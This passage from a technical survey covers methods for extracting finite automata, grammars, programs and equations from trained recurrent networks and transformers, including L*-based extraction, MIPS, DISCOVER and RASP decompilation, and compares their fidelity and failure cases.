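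The guarantee does not apply to LSTM networks, which have a second vector, the cell state, that the method does not constrain. On balanced brackets, the regularized LSTM settled into two hidden states, one for accepting and one for rejecting, and counted the open brackets in its cell state, so the two-state diagram does not show the counting. On handwritten digits read pixel by pixel, the best regularized LSTM had an error rate of 0.8%, compared with 13.6% for a regularized GRU, which has no cell state and is covered by the guarantee.

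In *Learning Finite State Representations of Recurrent Policy Networks*, Koul, Greydanus and Fern (2018) start with a network that has already learned to play a video game. They insert small networks, called quantized bottlenecks, that compress the hidden state and the observed screen into a few numbers and round each number to one of three values. After some retraining, each distinct combination of rounded values becomes a state of the automaton if it came from the hidden state, or an input symbol if it came from the screen. An automaton with 3 states and 10 input symbols played Pong perfectly.

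In *Re-understanding Finite-State Representations of Recurrent Policy Networks*, Danesh, Koul and colleagues (2021) pointed out that minimization can merge states that play different roles in the game. They instead reduced the unminimized machines in ways that kept the policy's decision points visible. The smallest automaton with a given behaviour is useful for checking equivalence, but a person may understand a larger one more easily.

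Ginn, Palmer and Hulden (2026), in *Neural Induction of Finite-State Transducers*, use the network only to build a good finite-state transducer, which is an automaton that also writes output at each transition. A transducer can, for example, turn "run" with the tags for third person singular present into "runs". They first align the letters of each input with those of its output, then train a simple recurrent network to predict each piece of output. A penalty during training encourages hidden states to settle near fixed points. K-means then groups the hidden states, and a classifier splits any group with conflicting transitions.

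An extracted transducer has no transition for a symbol that never occurred in a given state during extraction. Ginn and colleagues therefore also run the network on artificial inputs, such as known words with new combinations of tags. Without these inputs, accuracy on word inflection and pronunciation fell by up to 8 percentage points. Query-based extraction, in which the algorithm chooses the inputs, addresses this problem more systematically.

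On inflection, the extracted transducers came close to hand-built ones in many of the languages tested and matched them in Cebuano (86.5% of forms correct) and Tajik (93.8%). They did much worse in Tagalog, where they got 38% of forms correct and the hand-built ones got 78%. Turning spelling into pronunciation was harder, with accuracy ranging from 6% for Korean to 60% for Romanian. One reason is that the network reads from left to right, so it has to output a sound for the "c" in "cat" or "cent" before it reads the next letter.

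Ginn and colleagues suggest that an expert could correct an extracted transducer with small edits instead of spending about 40 hours building one. This is harder than it sounds because the extracted Cebuano transducer has 280 states, whereas the expert's has 30 and is just as accurate.

### Keeping the probabilities

When a group leads to several others on the same symbol, keeping only the most common transition discards information. Dong and colleagues keep all the transitions and give each a probability. Their program clusters the hidden states with k-means and rewrites each training text as the series of groups the network passed through, followed by the network's label. It arranges these series in a tree and merges nodes that have similar enough probabilities for what comes next. If the automaton's fidelity is below the level the user asked for, the program adds a group and starts again.

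In one example, a network processed a favourable film review. Its hidden states were in one group for the first three words and in a second group for the rest. The automaton gave "positive" a probability of 85% from the resulting state.

The automaton takes the series of groups as input, and only the network can produce that series from a new review. The automaton's fidelity of over 90% on real texts therefore shows how well the visited groups predict the network's label, not that an automaton could imitate the network by reading the words. Such an automaton can help an analyst study the network, but an edited copy can't replace the network.

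### Inputs that are not symbols

An automaton with a transition for every possible blood pressure or temperature in a patient record would be infinite. *MEME* (Kazhdan, Dimanov and colleagues, 2020) replaces the list of transitions with a small decision tree for each group, which predicts from the current measurements which group the network will enter next. For a network that detects from sensor data whether a room is occupied, k-means gave two groups, "occupied" and "empty". The tree for "occupied" relied mainly on the light level, presumably because people switch on the light when they come in. The extracted model matched the network on 95.9% of the test data with trees only two tests deep.

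Their second network used data from a patient's first 48 hours in intensive care to predict whether they would die in hospital. The program found three groups, which it named "healthy", "sick" and "uncertain". The original network never moved directly from "healthy" to "sick". With trees three tests deep, fidelity was 87.5%. Replacing the trees with small neural networks raised fidelity to 91.7%, but those networks were unreadable. Both figures come only from cases in which the original network was confident, with an output of at most 0.2 or at least 0.8, so they are little guide to fidelity for the borderline patients for whom a doctor would most want an explanation.

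The group names can also mislead. A group is named after an output class if more than 80% of its members have that label, and is otherwise called "uncertain". "Sick" therefore means that the network is about to predict death, not that the patient has a particular medical condition. When Kazhdan and colleagues asked for more groups, they got several with the same name. In a model with three such groups, the doctor who wants to remove the effect of a cancelled prescription would find no state for it. Grouping also hides how the network's hidden state changes within a group before it leaves. Kazhdan and colleagues can make up for this by giving the trees several earlier measurements, but the inputs then take longer to read.

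In *Passive Learning of Lattice Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks*, Slimi, Le Gall and Lemesle (2025) label transitions with intervals. One transition might apply to every number from 0 to 10. If an input contains several measurements, each has its own interval. Their program builds a tree of sequences and merges similar states, much as Merrill and Tsilivis do. They tested it on the Tomita grammars, replacing one symbol with numbers from 0 to 10 and the other with negative numbers down to −10. The extracted automata had 1 to 4 states and matched the networks on all the test data for all seven languages.

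The user has to divide the possible inputs into classes before extraction. In these languages only the sign of a number matters, so dividing at 0 restores the original two-symbol task. If the division is too coarse, the program can detect that two sequences with the same classes received different outputs, and the user can try a finer one. With 17 clinical measurements, finding a good division may take most of the effort.

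### Where the groups are not states

Clustering returns groups even when a network has no separate states. Torre, Viscione and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability of RNNs emulating Hidden Markov Models*, trained networks to imitate processes that jump at random between a few hidden states, each with its own probabilities for three possible outputs. The networks received random noise as input and learned to reproduce the statistics of the outputs. Without noise, every network settled at a single point, rather than having a stable resting point for each state of the process. With noise, the network's hidden state circled along a closed loop, moving slowly through some regions and quickly between them.

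For a process with two states, the slow regions correspond to the states, and k-means would probably find them. Torre and colleagues also arranged up to five states in a row, with output probabilities that changed gradually from one end to the other. The networks formed no additional slow regions and represented the finer differences in how they computed outputs from positions on the loop. K-means with $K = 5$ would cut the loop into five pieces, but the algorithm would determine the boundaries, not the network. The loop also widened with stronger noise, so groups fitted at one noise level might be wrong at another.

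Counting causes a similar failure. An LSTM that tracks open brackets needs a different internal state for each depth, but a finite automaton can cover depths only up to some limit. Merrill and Tsilivis suggest extracting an automaton with a counter from such networks. Van Rossem and Saxe accept that networks trained on more complex or continuous data may need a different kind of mathematical description. Adding more groups raises fidelity in these cases, but the automaton gets larger and still lacks the simple rule, such as "add one for each opening bracket", that a person would want to read and change.

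## Building an automaton by querying the network

Query-based extraction starts with the smallest possible automaton, runs chosen inputs through the network, and adds a state only when the network's outputs require one. Clustering instead uses the sequences the analyst recorded, and the analyst has to guess how many groups are enough. Many query-based methods adapt L*, an algorithm that Dana Angluin published in 1987 for learning an unknown regular language (one that a finite automaton can recognize).

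### Angluin's L* algorithm

L* relies on a teacher that answers two kinds of query. In a membership query, the algorithm submits a sequence and the teacher accepts or rejects it. In an equivalence query, the algorithm submits an automaton and the teacher either confirms it or returns a counterexample.

The algorithm keeps the answers in an observation table. Each row stands for the beginning of a sequence and each column for an ending, and the cell holds the teacher's answer for the two joined together. Beginnings with identical rows count as the same state. For the language "even number of 1s", one column is enough, and its ending is the empty sequence:

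| Beginning | Answer | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| (empty) | accept | first state |
| 0 | accept | same row as (empty) |
| 1 | reject | matches no state so far, so it becomes the second state |
| 10 | reject | same row as 1 |
| 11 | accept | same row as (empty) |

L* first fills in the rows for the empty sequence and its two one-symbol extensions. The row for 1 differs from the row for the empty sequence, so 1 becomes a state, and the algorithm adds its extensions, 10 and 11. Every extension now matches an existing state, so the table is closed and its rows give the transitions. In both states, 0 leads back to the same state and 1 leads to the other. Five membership queries have produced the automaton with the states Even and Odd, and the teacher confirms it.

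The stricter task that also requires an even number of 0s shows why L* needs counterexamples. The teacher rejects both 0 and 1, so L* can't tell them apart using only the empty ending, and it first proposes an automaton with two states. This automaton rejects 11, which belongs to the language. L* takes the ending 1 from this counterexample and adds it as a column. The teacher rejects 01 but accepts 11, so the rows for 0 and 1 now differ, and L* proposes an automaton with three states. The new automaton wrongly accepts 010, and L* uses that counterexample to find the fourth state.

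L* always proposes the smallest automaton that fits all the answers so far. If the language is regular and the teacher makes no mistakes, it ends with the smallest correct automaton. Its running time is polynomial in the number of states, the size of the alphabet and the length of the longest counterexample.

### The network as teacher

In *Extracting Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks Using Queries and Counterexamples*, Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav put a trained network in the teacher's place. It can answer a membership query simply by processing the sequence. Equivalence queries are the difficulty, since no algorithm can answer them for every recurrent network. Weiss and colleagues approximate the answer by comparing the proposed automaton with a second, rougher one, whose states are regions of the network's hidden-state space. At first a single region covers the whole space. Each equivalence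 query then runs as follows:

1. Explore the network and the proposed automaton side by side, one symbol at a time. Record which region each hidden state falls in and which state the proposed automaton has reached. Go no further from a region that the search has already explored.
2. If the network and the proposed automaton disagree about a sequence along the way, return it as a counterexample.
3. If two sequences lead to the same region but to different states of the proposed automaton, find an ending after which those two states give different answers. Run the network on both sequences with that ending attached.
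4. If the network contradicts the proposed automaton on either one, return that sequence as a counterexample. Otherwise the region contains hidden states that behave differently, so split it and continue the search.

For the two-unit network from the previous section, whose hidden state is near (1, 0) after an even number of 1s and near (0, 1) after an odd number, L* has proposed an automaton with the states Even and Odd. After the symbol 1, the hidden state is still in the only region, but the automaton has moved from Even to Odd. The empty ending is enough to tell these states apart, and the network accepts the empty sequence and rejects 1, just as the automaton does. The automaton therefore stays unchanged, and the region has to be split. Once (1.00, 0.00) and (0.05, 0.95) are in separate regions, the search finds no more conflicts and accepts the automaton.

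Each split uses a support vector machine, a classifier that draws the boundary as far as possible from the examples on either side. Hidden states close to the one that caused the conflict therefore tend to end up in the same region as that state. A split adds exactly one region regardless of the number of hidden units, whereas quantization multiplies the number of cells with every unit.

With a partition this coarse, the search can accept a wrong automaton early on. Weiss and colleagues therefore make the first split much finer, cutting along the ten dimensions in which the conflicting hidden states differ most. They also test some extra sequences before accepting a proposal. When they removed both precautions, the search usually accepted the first proposal. Most of the resulting automata had about two states, and their fidelity was between 54% and 75%.

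The method guarantees that a concrete input justifies every state in the final automaton. Weiss and colleagues check each counterexample on the network itself, and L* adds states only to fit the network's outputs. A large automaton therefore means that the network's behaviour is complicated. In a clustering method, a bad partition can create states that correspond to nothing in the network. The method doesn't guarantee that the automaton is complete, however. The proposed automaton and the rough one can both miss the same behaviour, so their agreement doesn't prove that either is equivalent to the network. In one test, the search accepted a two-state automaton for an LSTM trained on a language that needs five states, and the match was poor.

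### Size, speed and fidelity

In the extended version of the study, the method recovered the correct automaton in under a second from every network trained on the seven Tomita grammars. In a harder test, Weiss and colleagues trained six networks on each of 30 randomly generated automata, 180 networks in all, and limited each extraction to 30 seconds. The random automata had 5 or 10 states and alphabets of 3 or 5 letters. In groups where every network had learned its language perfectly, the extracted automata agreed with the networks on every test string, including strings of 1,000 symbols.

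They ran quantization and k-means on the same networks. The table gives averages over ten networks of each type, with 100 hidden units per layer and target languages that need 10 states:

| Network | Method | Time | States | Fidelity on strings of 100 symbols |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | queries | 21 s | 23 | 99% |
| LSTM | k-means | 63 s | 12 | 75% |
| LSTM | quantization | 501 s (cut off) | 83,402 | 100%, but on only 32% of strings |
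| GRU | queries | 14 s | 23 | 100% |
| GRU | k-means | 27 s | 10.5 | 94% |
| GRU | quantization | 500 s (cut off) | 103,488 | 100%, but on only 34% of strings |

The quantized automata lacked transitions for the remaining strings. K-means produced automata of about the right size for the target languages, but these automata matched the networks less well. The query method's automata averaged more than twice the necessary size. L* does not tolerate noise, so if a network deviates from its language on a few sequences, the automaton needs extra states for them.

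Random sampling is a simpler way to answer equivalence queries, and it was good enough for all the Tomita grammars. It failed on balanced parentheses mixed with the letters a to z, because random strings over 28 symbols hardly ever contain properly nested pairs. With the directed search and 400 seconds per network, L* built automata that handled increasingly deep nesting, up to depth 8, and the final ones matched the networks on 99.98% of the training data. With random sampling, the automata reached depths 2 and 3 and matched the networks on 87% and 94% of the data. One counterexample from random sampling took almost four minutes to find and was full of irrelevant letters. Those from the directed search were mostly bare brackets such as "((()))", and each took at most 14 seconds to find.

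### Faults in networks with perfect test scores

A counterexample is a string that the network and the proposed automaton classify differently, and sometimes the network's classification is the wrong one. Weiss and colleagues trained an LSTM to recognize simple email addresses until it made no mistakes on 40,000 training examples and 2,000 test examples. Within seconds, the search for counterexamples found that the network accepted "25.net", "5x.nem" and "2hs.net", none of which contains an @ sign. Random sampling found no such error in 400 seconds.

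Another LSTM with perfect scores had learned to accept strings in which the digits 1 to 5 appear in order, with letters scattered among them. After 9.5 seconds, L* produced the correct automaton for this language, which needs only seven states. After another 85 seconds, the search found that the network wrongly accepted "aca11". By the 400-second limit, the automaton had grown to 118 states and matched the network on all the training data and over 99.9% of random strings. For a network trained on a simple list format, the automaton reached 441 states.

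The seven-state automaton is easy to read, but it describes the language the designer had in mind. The 118-state automaton describes the network better, but hardly anyone could follow it. A developer who only wants to know whether the network can be trusted may need neither, since "aca11" is enough to decide that. Someone who plans to run the automaton in place of the network might even prefer the early seven-state proposal, for the same reason that Giles and colleagues' automata sometimes did better than their networks.

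Giving the extraction more time helps little when a network has learned its language badly. Weiss and colleagues trained LSTMs with 50 hidden units per layer on random languages with 10 states and 10 letters, and the LSTMs averaged 74% accuracy. When they raised the time limit from 50 to 1,000 seconds, the average automaton grew from 116 to 810 states, but fidelity on strings of 1,000 symbols rose only from 85% to 90%. L* spent most of the time filling in its table. An equivalence query took less than 1.5 seconds on average, while every 1,000-second run spent at least 314 seconds revising a single proposal. Weiss and colleagues suggest replacing L* with a more efficient variant, which would save time but not make the automaton smaller.

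### Networks that output probabilities

A network trained as a language model gives a probability for each possible next symbol instead of accepting or rejecting sequences. Weiss and colleagues turn it into an acceptor by choosing a threshold $t$ and counting a sequence as accepted if the network gives every symbol, and then the end of the sequence, a probability of at least $t$. The result is an ordinary automaton, but its language depends on the analyst's choice of $t$.

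They tried this with $t = 0.01$ on a GRU trained on three kinds of nested brackets. After 128 seconds, L* had built an automaton with 26 states that recognized many correct nestings up to depth 3. The next automaton had 47 states because the search had found irregularities in the network, such as its acceptance of the incorrectly nested "[([a]])". Sampling counterexamples from the network's own predictions worked worse. The first counterexample found this way had 57 symbols, and L* was still processing it when the 400-second limit ran out.

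A weighted automaton keeps the numbers instead of cutting them off at a threshold. Okudono, Waga and colleagues (2019), in *Weighted Automata Extraction from Recurrent Neural Networks via Regression on State Spaces*, extract automata that assign a sequence $w = w_1 \dots w_n$ the value

$$f(w) = \alpha^\top A_{w_1} A_{w_2} \cdots A_{w_n}\, \beta$$

Here $\alpha$ holds a starting weight for each state, each symbol has its own matrix $A$ of transition weights, and $\beta$ converts the final weights into an output. The observation table now contains numbers, and it is closed when every extension's row is a weighted sum of the rows for existing states, rather than a copy of one of them. To look for counterexamples, Okudono and colleagues fit a regression that predicts the automaton's weights from the network's hidden state, and use it to choose which sequences to try next.

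The experiments used networks trained to imitate random weighted automata with outputs between 0 and 1. The mean squared error was about 0.0004, or a typical error of 0.02. On networks trained with uniformly random sequences, a plain breadth-first search did as well in about the same time. The regression helped more when the training data excluded some patterns, as real data usually do. The extracted automata ran about 1,300 times faster than the networks, even though only the networks used a graphics processor.

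Weighted automata are harder to read than ordinary automata. A weighted automaton is in a mixture of all its states at once, and the weights can be negative. In a three-state example from Okudono and colleagues, the weights after two symbols are 50, −14 and 7, and the output is 21. Leaving out negligible weights makes the diagrams clearer. For a network that scored balanced parentheses by depth, the remaining arrows showed an automaton that tracked nesting to depth 1, or to depth 2 after a more thorough search. Weiss and colleagues later adapted L* to extract deterministic weighted automata, which are in only one state at a time.

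### Grammars for nested structure

A finite automaton needs more states for every additional level of nesting, but a grammar can cover all levels with two rules: a balanced sequence $S$ is either empty or has the form $(S)S$. Yellin and Weiss (2021), in *Synthesizing Context-free Grammars from Recurrent Neural Networks*, get such rules from the series of automata that L* proposes. If each automaton extends the last by the same pattern, their algorithm identifies the pattern and converts it into a context-free grammar. This grammar can correct the network on deeply nested sequences, where the network becomes less accurate. The method covers only some context-free grammars, and irregularities like those in the GRU above presumably make the pattern harder to find.

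Barbot, Bollig and colleagues (2021), in *Extracting Context-Free Grammars from Recurrent Neural Networks*, learn the nesting directly. The user states which symbols open a level, which close one and which do neither. Each well-formed sequence then becomes a tree, in which an opening bracket has two branches, one for what it encloses and one for the matching bracket and everything after it. A version of L* for trees learns a tree automaton, which assigns states to whole branches rather than to beginnings of sequences. A program then converts the automaton into a grammar. To find counterexamples, Barbot and colleagues combine random sampling with a guided search through the network.

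In November 2026, da Silva and Yovine replaced that search with random trees, so their version needs only a model's yes-or-no answers and also works on transformers. When they tested it on exact recognizers for the 15 languages in Barbot and colleagues' study, each extraction took about 1,100 to 4,900 membership queries and produced a grammar of at most seven rules.

For the transformer trained on balanced brackets, querying only well-formed sequences gave the correct two-rule grammar. However, the transformer also accepted 9,535 of the 12,001 unbalanced sequences that the learner tried, which were not a random sample. A grammar that included this behaviour had 259 rules, most of them duplicates or unreachable. Removing the excess rules is not straightforward, because grammars of this kind, unlike finite automata, have no unique smallest form.

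A list of the wrongly accepted sequences, sorted by type, is easier to use. One artificial recognizer accepted balanced sequences but also accepted them with one extra closing bracket in front. All 1,777 errors the learner found had too many closing brackets, so a reader could guess the fault from that pattern alone.

*Passive Model Learning of Visibly Deterministic Context-free Grammars* (Muškardin and Burgstaller, 2025) presents a method that learns from a fixed set of labelled strings, without queries. A network could supply the labels, but the user has to specify in advance which symbols open and close a level of nesting. V-Star, a 2024 method that da Silva and Yovine describe, infers the nesting from program inputs such as JSON and XML files.

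### Large alphabets and natural language

L* has to try every symbol in every state. With $n$ states, $k$ symbols and $m$ endings, its table has up to $n(k+1)m$ cells. For 10 states and 5 endings, that is 1,450 cells with the 28 symbols of the parentheses task and about 2.5 million with a vocabulary of 50,000 words. Even with only 15 symbols, Okudono and colleagues' extractions often came close to their time limit of 10,000 seconds.

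The interval transitions of Slimi and colleagues avoid this problem for measurements, but words have no natural order, so someone would first have to decide which words belong together. Slimi and colleagues' 2025 tests and da Silva and Yovine's 2026 tests used only artificial languages, so they don't show whether the methods would work on ordinary sentences. Ginn and colleagues' transducers process real words letter by letter, but they were built by clustering rather than by querying the network. Even the first step of Barbot and colleagues' method is a problem in ordinary text, because a word like "that" opens a clause in one sentence and points at something in the next.

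## Rewriting a recurrent network as a program or an equation

An automaton can store information about a sequence only in its current state, so it needs a separate state for every combination of facts it has to store. A program can keep each fact in its own variable and apply the same formula whatever the values are.

Suppose a network reads digits from 0 to 9 and, after each one, outputs the sum of the last five. An automaton for this task must store the previous four digits, which takes 10,000 states and 100,000 transitions, while a program needs five variables and one sum. To get the sum of the last four digits instead, an analyst can delete one term from the program, but would have to change the output of 90,000 transitions in the automaton.

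A program can track brackets nested to any depth with one counter, but an automaton would need infinitely many states. For binary addition, a program saves little space. If it works from the last digit to the first, it needs only one carry variable for numbers of any length, but an automaton that writes a digit at each transition needs only two states. The program's formulas are still easier to recognize as addition.

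Programs are harder to obtain than automata. Besides finding the states and transitions, someone has to work out which variables the states stand for and which formulas connect them. Programs are also harder to check, because no algorithm can decide for every pair of programs whether they agree on all inputs.

### From hidden states to Python

Michaud, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *Opening the AI black box*, automated this work for small recurrent networks. Their method is called MIPS, for mechanistic-interpretability-based program synthesis, and has six steps:

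1. Train networks of different sizes on the task and keep the smallest one found that gets every answer right on a large test batch.
2. Simplify the network's weights without changing its outputs.
3. Look for whole numbers or bits in the recorded hidden states.
4. Build a lookup table that gives the next values for every combination of current values and input.
5. Search for short formulas that reproduce the table.
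6. Insert the formulas into a Python loop.

The second step relies on the fact that many sets of weights give the same outputs. If the hidden state follows $h(t) = W h(t-1) + V x(t) + b$, it can be multiplied by any invertible matrix $A$, provided that the weights change to match:

$$W' = A W A^{-1}, \qquad V' = A V, \qquad b' = A b$$

MIPS chooses $A$ so that as many weights as possible become 0 or 1, and rounds any weight within 0.01 of a whole number. For the task of summing the last five numbers, MIPS without this simplification produced a program with starting values such as 198 and 483 and five formulas that mixed the variables together. With the simplification, the program shifted each number to the next variable and added up all five. Both programs compute the same sums, but an analyst would know how to edit only the second.

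In the third step, MIPS checks whether the hidden states lie on a regular grid. If the hidden state is a single number that takes the values 1.7, 3.2, 6.2 and 7.7, the gaps are multiples of 1.5, so the values are $1.5k + 0.2$ with $k$ equal to 1, 2, 4 and 5. MIPS then works with $k$ instead of the original values. With several hidden units, $k$ becomes a list of whole numbers and the spacing becomes a matrix.

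Two bits have four combinations, so they show up as four clusters. MIPS tries every way of assigning combinations to clusters and keeps the one that gives the shortest program. Four clusters have only 24 possible assignments, but sixteen have over 20 trillion.

### Binary addition from start to finish

The network for binary addition reads one digit of each number at every step, beginning with the last. Michaud and colleagues recorded 10,000 of its hidden states, which formed four tight clusters. In the labelling that MIPS chose, one bit is the digit the network outputs and the other is the carry. The next values depend only on how many of three bits equal 1, namely the old carry and the two new digits:

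| Number of 1s | Output digit | New carry |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 |

With more readable variable names, the formulas that MIPS found are:

```
output = carry ^ x ^ y
carry = (carry + x + y) > 1
```

The symbol `^` is Python's "exclusive or", which here gives 1 if an odd number of the three bits are 1. To add 3 and 1, the program reads 011 and 001 from the right. The rightmost digits are both 1, so it outputs 0 and carries 1. The middle digits are 1 and 0, and the carry is 1, so it again outputs 0 and carries 1. The leftmost digits are both 0, so it outputs the carry. The result is 100, or 4.

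This is the ripple-carry adder, a standard method in digital circuits. Michaud and colleagues also proved that the program correctly adds binary numbers of any length. They had to write the proof by hand in Dafny, a language with a built-in proof checker. The proof shows that the program is accurate but not that it is faithful to the network, which could still make mistakes on numbers longer than those it was tested on.

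### What MIPS solved

MIPS produced a perfect program for 32 of 62 tasks. Michaud and colleagues had kept only tasks that their networks learned perfectly, so all 30 failures involved networks with no known faults.

They also gave the tasks to GPT-4 Turbo, OpenAI's latest model in January 2024, which solved 30. MIPS alone solved 13 of the tasks, GPT-4 Turbo alone solved 11, and neither solved 19. The comparison is outdated, since current models write far better code. It is also weak evidence about extraction, because GPT-4 Turbo was not given the networks. It had three attempts to guess each program from a short list of inputs and outputs.

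MIPS solved binary addition but not addition in bases 3 to 7, and running totals modulo 3 but not modulo 4 to 8. It found the parity of the last three bits but not of the last four. Michaud and colleagues trace most failures to hidden states that do not lie cleanly on a grid. In one task, computing the difference between the absolute values of two successive numbers, noise put a few wrong integers into the lookup table. A person could still spot the formula, but a search that requires it to fit every row could not. In other tasks, such as finding the most frequent number, the network stored information in continuous quantities, so its hidden states formed no grid.

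Clustering methods, which keep only the most common transition, would still return an automaton in such cases, though perhaps a wrong one.

*Weights to Code* (Zhang, Bi and colleagues, 2026) avoids the grid by training a transformer with restricted parts. Its attention heads can only copy a number from one position to another, and each of its small subnetworks computes one number from two others. During training, each choice of input gradually narrows to a single one. A program then checks whether each head follows a simple rule, such as "copy the previous value", and searches for a formula for each subnetwork.

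The results were close to those of MIPS on the tasks that both methods covered, although accuracy on binary addition was 99% rather than 100%. Accuracy was only 67% on dividing a binary number by 3, which MIPS had also failed to solve. Zhang and colleagues also extracted programs for five tasks with continuous values, such as a moving average, which MIPS cannot handle. But the method can't be used on an ordinary network that has already been trained, since extraction depends on the special design.

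### An equation for the hidden state

A network trained to reverse a list of up to six letters has to remember the whole list before it can output anything. There are about 321 million such lists, so an automaton would need about as many states. McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, describe the hidden state of such a network with one equation. Their method, DISCOVER, treats a list as a set of fillers (the letters), each paired with a role (its position). The vector $E$ that stores the list is approximately

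$$E \approx W\Big(\sum_i f_i \otimes r_i\Big) + b$$

Here $f_i$ is the vector for a letter and $r_i$ is the vector for its position. The symbol $\otimes$ multiplies every number in one vector by every number in the other. $W$ stretches and rotates the result, and $b$ shifts it.

In a simple case, A, B and C are the numbers 1, 2 and 3, and the two positions are (1, 0) and (0, 1). C in first place gives (3, 0), A in second place gives (0, 1), and the list CA is their sum, (3, 1). AC would be (1, 3), so the two orders have different sums. The full task needs only 26 letter vectors and 21 position vectors, where each position is identified by its distance from both ends of the list.

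McCoy and colleagues trained ten recurrent networks to reverse lists. In each network, an encoder turned the list into a single vector, and a decoder wrote out the reversed list. They fitted the equation to the encoder's vectors, then gave the decoder the equation's vectors instead. In all ten networks, the decoder still produced the whole correct list at least 99.98% of the time. The fit depended on which roles the equation gave the letters. Counting positions only from the left worked poorly, and giving every letter the same role failed. Across four network designs and three list tasks, the lowest average accuracy was 97.3%.

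The equation also allows precise edits. To make a network that has read WXC behave as if it had read WXD, McCoy and colleagues subtract the term for C in third place from the hidden state and add the term for D in that place. The decoder then outputs DXW. In the small networks that store the list in a single vector, such edits almost always worked. However, they change only the hidden state for one input, not the network's weights.

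In a further test, they fitted the equation without certain pairs, such as C in third place, then tried it on lists containing those pairs. It predicted the vectors well for most networks. It could not have done so if a network stored each pair of letter and position in its own arbitrary way.

DISCOVER also worked on large language models, which are transformers. McCoy and colleagues replaced the vectors for the input at every layer of GPT-OSS, an open model from OpenAI, while it did arithmetic, logic, code and grammar tasks. Average accuracy fell by at most 2.36 percentage points on any of the six tasks. Across 31 kinds of edit, such as moving an adjective from the object of a sentence to the subject, the model responded as intended 90.3% of the time on average.

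For these tests, the researchers had to specify the roles themselves, such as "adjective that describes the object", and the inputs followed fixed patterns. The equation may also contain more information than the network does. For example, an equation that uses positions counted from both ends can perfectly match a network that uses only positions counted from the left. The equation also does not explain how the encoder computes its vectors or how the decoder uses them. An analyst could replace the encoder with the equation, but the decoder would still be unreadable.

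### Decompiling a transformer

*Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP* (Huang, Bakalova and colleagues, 2026) starts from a complete program and makes it smaller. Each position in a transformer uses attention to take a weighted average of information from earlier positions, instead of receiving a hidden state passed from step to step. RASP is a family of programming languages with corresponding operations. A RASP program selects positions, averages a variable over them and transforms the result.

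The first stage rewrites the whole transformer as a program. Each route that information can take through the network gets its own variable, and most variables can be read as amounts of particular symbols or positions. Huang and colleagues prove that the program gives exactly the same outputs if a fixed linear step can replace layer normalization, which rescales vectors inside the network. The program is usually far too long to read. When the task was to find the most frequent symbol in a sequence, a one-layer transformer became 56 lines and a four-layer one became 16,201,616.

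In the second stage, the method uses a causal test to choose which parts of the program to keep. It removes parts, or replaces them with constants, and checks whether the predictions still match the original network's. Where possible, it then replaces the remaining matrices with standard operations such as "find the same symbol". Both programs for finding the most frequent symbol shrank to the same three lines, which count each symbol and choose the one with the highest count.

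Another program handles brackets nested up to four deep. It compares the numbers of opening and closing brackets so far, allows another opening bracket while fewer than four are open, and allows the sequence to end when the numbers are equal. Huang and colleagues worked out this threshold rule, which the method did not print, by examining the inputs and outputs of one remaining operation.

They trained transformers on sequences of up to about 50 symbols and tested them on up to 150:

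| Tasks | Transformer still worked on long sequences | Program extracted |
|---|---|---|
| 11 algorithmic tasks | 8 | 8 |
| 17 formal languages | 14 | 9 |

The three algorithmic tasks that failed were copying sequences with repeated symbols, parity, and binary addition. Very short programs can compute parity and addition if a variable can carry information forward, and MIPS found such programs in recurrent networks. A transformer has no such variable, and these transformers had not learned the tasks properly. The parity transformer's accuracy fell from 94% on short sequences to 63% on the longest.

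Huang and colleagues take such failures as evidence that the networks probably rely on shortcuts that no simple program describes. That is plausible for these three tasks, but it doesn't explain why extraction also failed on five languages where the transformer was perfect at every length tested. There, the transformer depended on layer normalization in a way that no linear step could reproduce. One of the five languages, the Tomita grammar that forbids three 0s in a row, is easy to recover from recurrent networks by clustering.

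The final programs are also less exact than the first stage suggests, because Huang and colleagues accept a program if it matches the network on at least 90% of test inputs. They have tested the method only on small transformers trained for a single task, not on language models.

### Same outputs, different computation

Two programs can agree on every input and still calculate their answers differently. Zhang and colleagues show this with a simulated spring, whose position $y_t$ depends on the inputs $x_t$. Their network normally learned the first formula below. When they blocked its access to the two most recent positions, it learned the second:

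$$y_t = y_{t-1} - y_{t-2} + x_t$$

$$y_t = -y_{t-3} + x_t + x_{t-1}$$

Substituting the first formula into itself gives the second, so their outputs are identical, but the same edit can affect them differently. Suppose the spring starts at rest, the first input is 1 and all later inputs are 0. Both formulas give positions 1, 1, 0. If an analyst halves the coefficient of $x_t$, the first formula gives 0.5, 0.5, 0 and the second gives 0.5, 1, 0. To predict the effect of a change inside the network, the analyst therefore needs the formula that the network uses.

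A program fitted only to outputs, such as one distilled from a game-playing policy by imitating its moves, gives no direct evidence about this. MIPS provides more evidence because its variables come from the network's hidden states. But it counts a task as solved whenever the program's answers are all correct, and it chooses the meaning of each cluster by the length of the resulting code. A stronger test for the adder would be to move the hidden state from a "carry 0" cluster to the matching "carry 1" cluster halfway through a sum and check whether the next digit flips.

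DISCOVER includes tests of this kind, and they support its account of what the vectors contain. The pruning tests for RASP show that the part of a network left after pruning is enough to produce most of the full network's outputs, but not that it is the only such part. Pruning the same network more or less strictly can give a different program. Programs also leave out some of the wiring. Huang and colleagues trained ten transformers from different random starting weights to find the most frequent symbol. After pruning, the networks had seven different structures but all gave the same program.

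A network can be hard to explain even when a good program for its task is easy to write. *AlgZoo*, a collection of tiny models that the Alignment Research Center (ARC) published in January 2026, includes a recurrent network with 432 parameters that finds the position of the second-largest of ten numbers with 95.3% accuracy. ARC worked out roughly what five of its 16 hidden units do. One, for example, tracks the largest number up to the step before last. The researchers used this to build a network by hand that is 99% accurate, but they could not match most of the trained network's units to units in the handmade one.

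ARC's demanding standard is that an explanation should let someone calculate a network's accuracy from its weights at least as precisely as they could by running the network on random inputs with the same computing power. For a 10-parameter network that compares two numbers, ARC calculated an error rate of about 1 in 13,000, very close to the measured rate. ARC roughly met the standard for a 32-parameter network, and would consider meeting it for the 432-parameter network a major breakthrough.

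## Exact conversion of an ensemble or network into one tree or circuit

Every tree ensemble can be converted exactly into a single tree. The thresholds in the ensemble's trees divide the input space into boxes. Two inputs in the same box pass and fail the same tests, so the ensemble gives them the same output. A single tree that tests an input until only one box remains therefore matches the ensemble on every input.

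If feature $j$ has $t_j$ different thresholds, the number of boxes is

$$\prod_j (t_j + 1)$$

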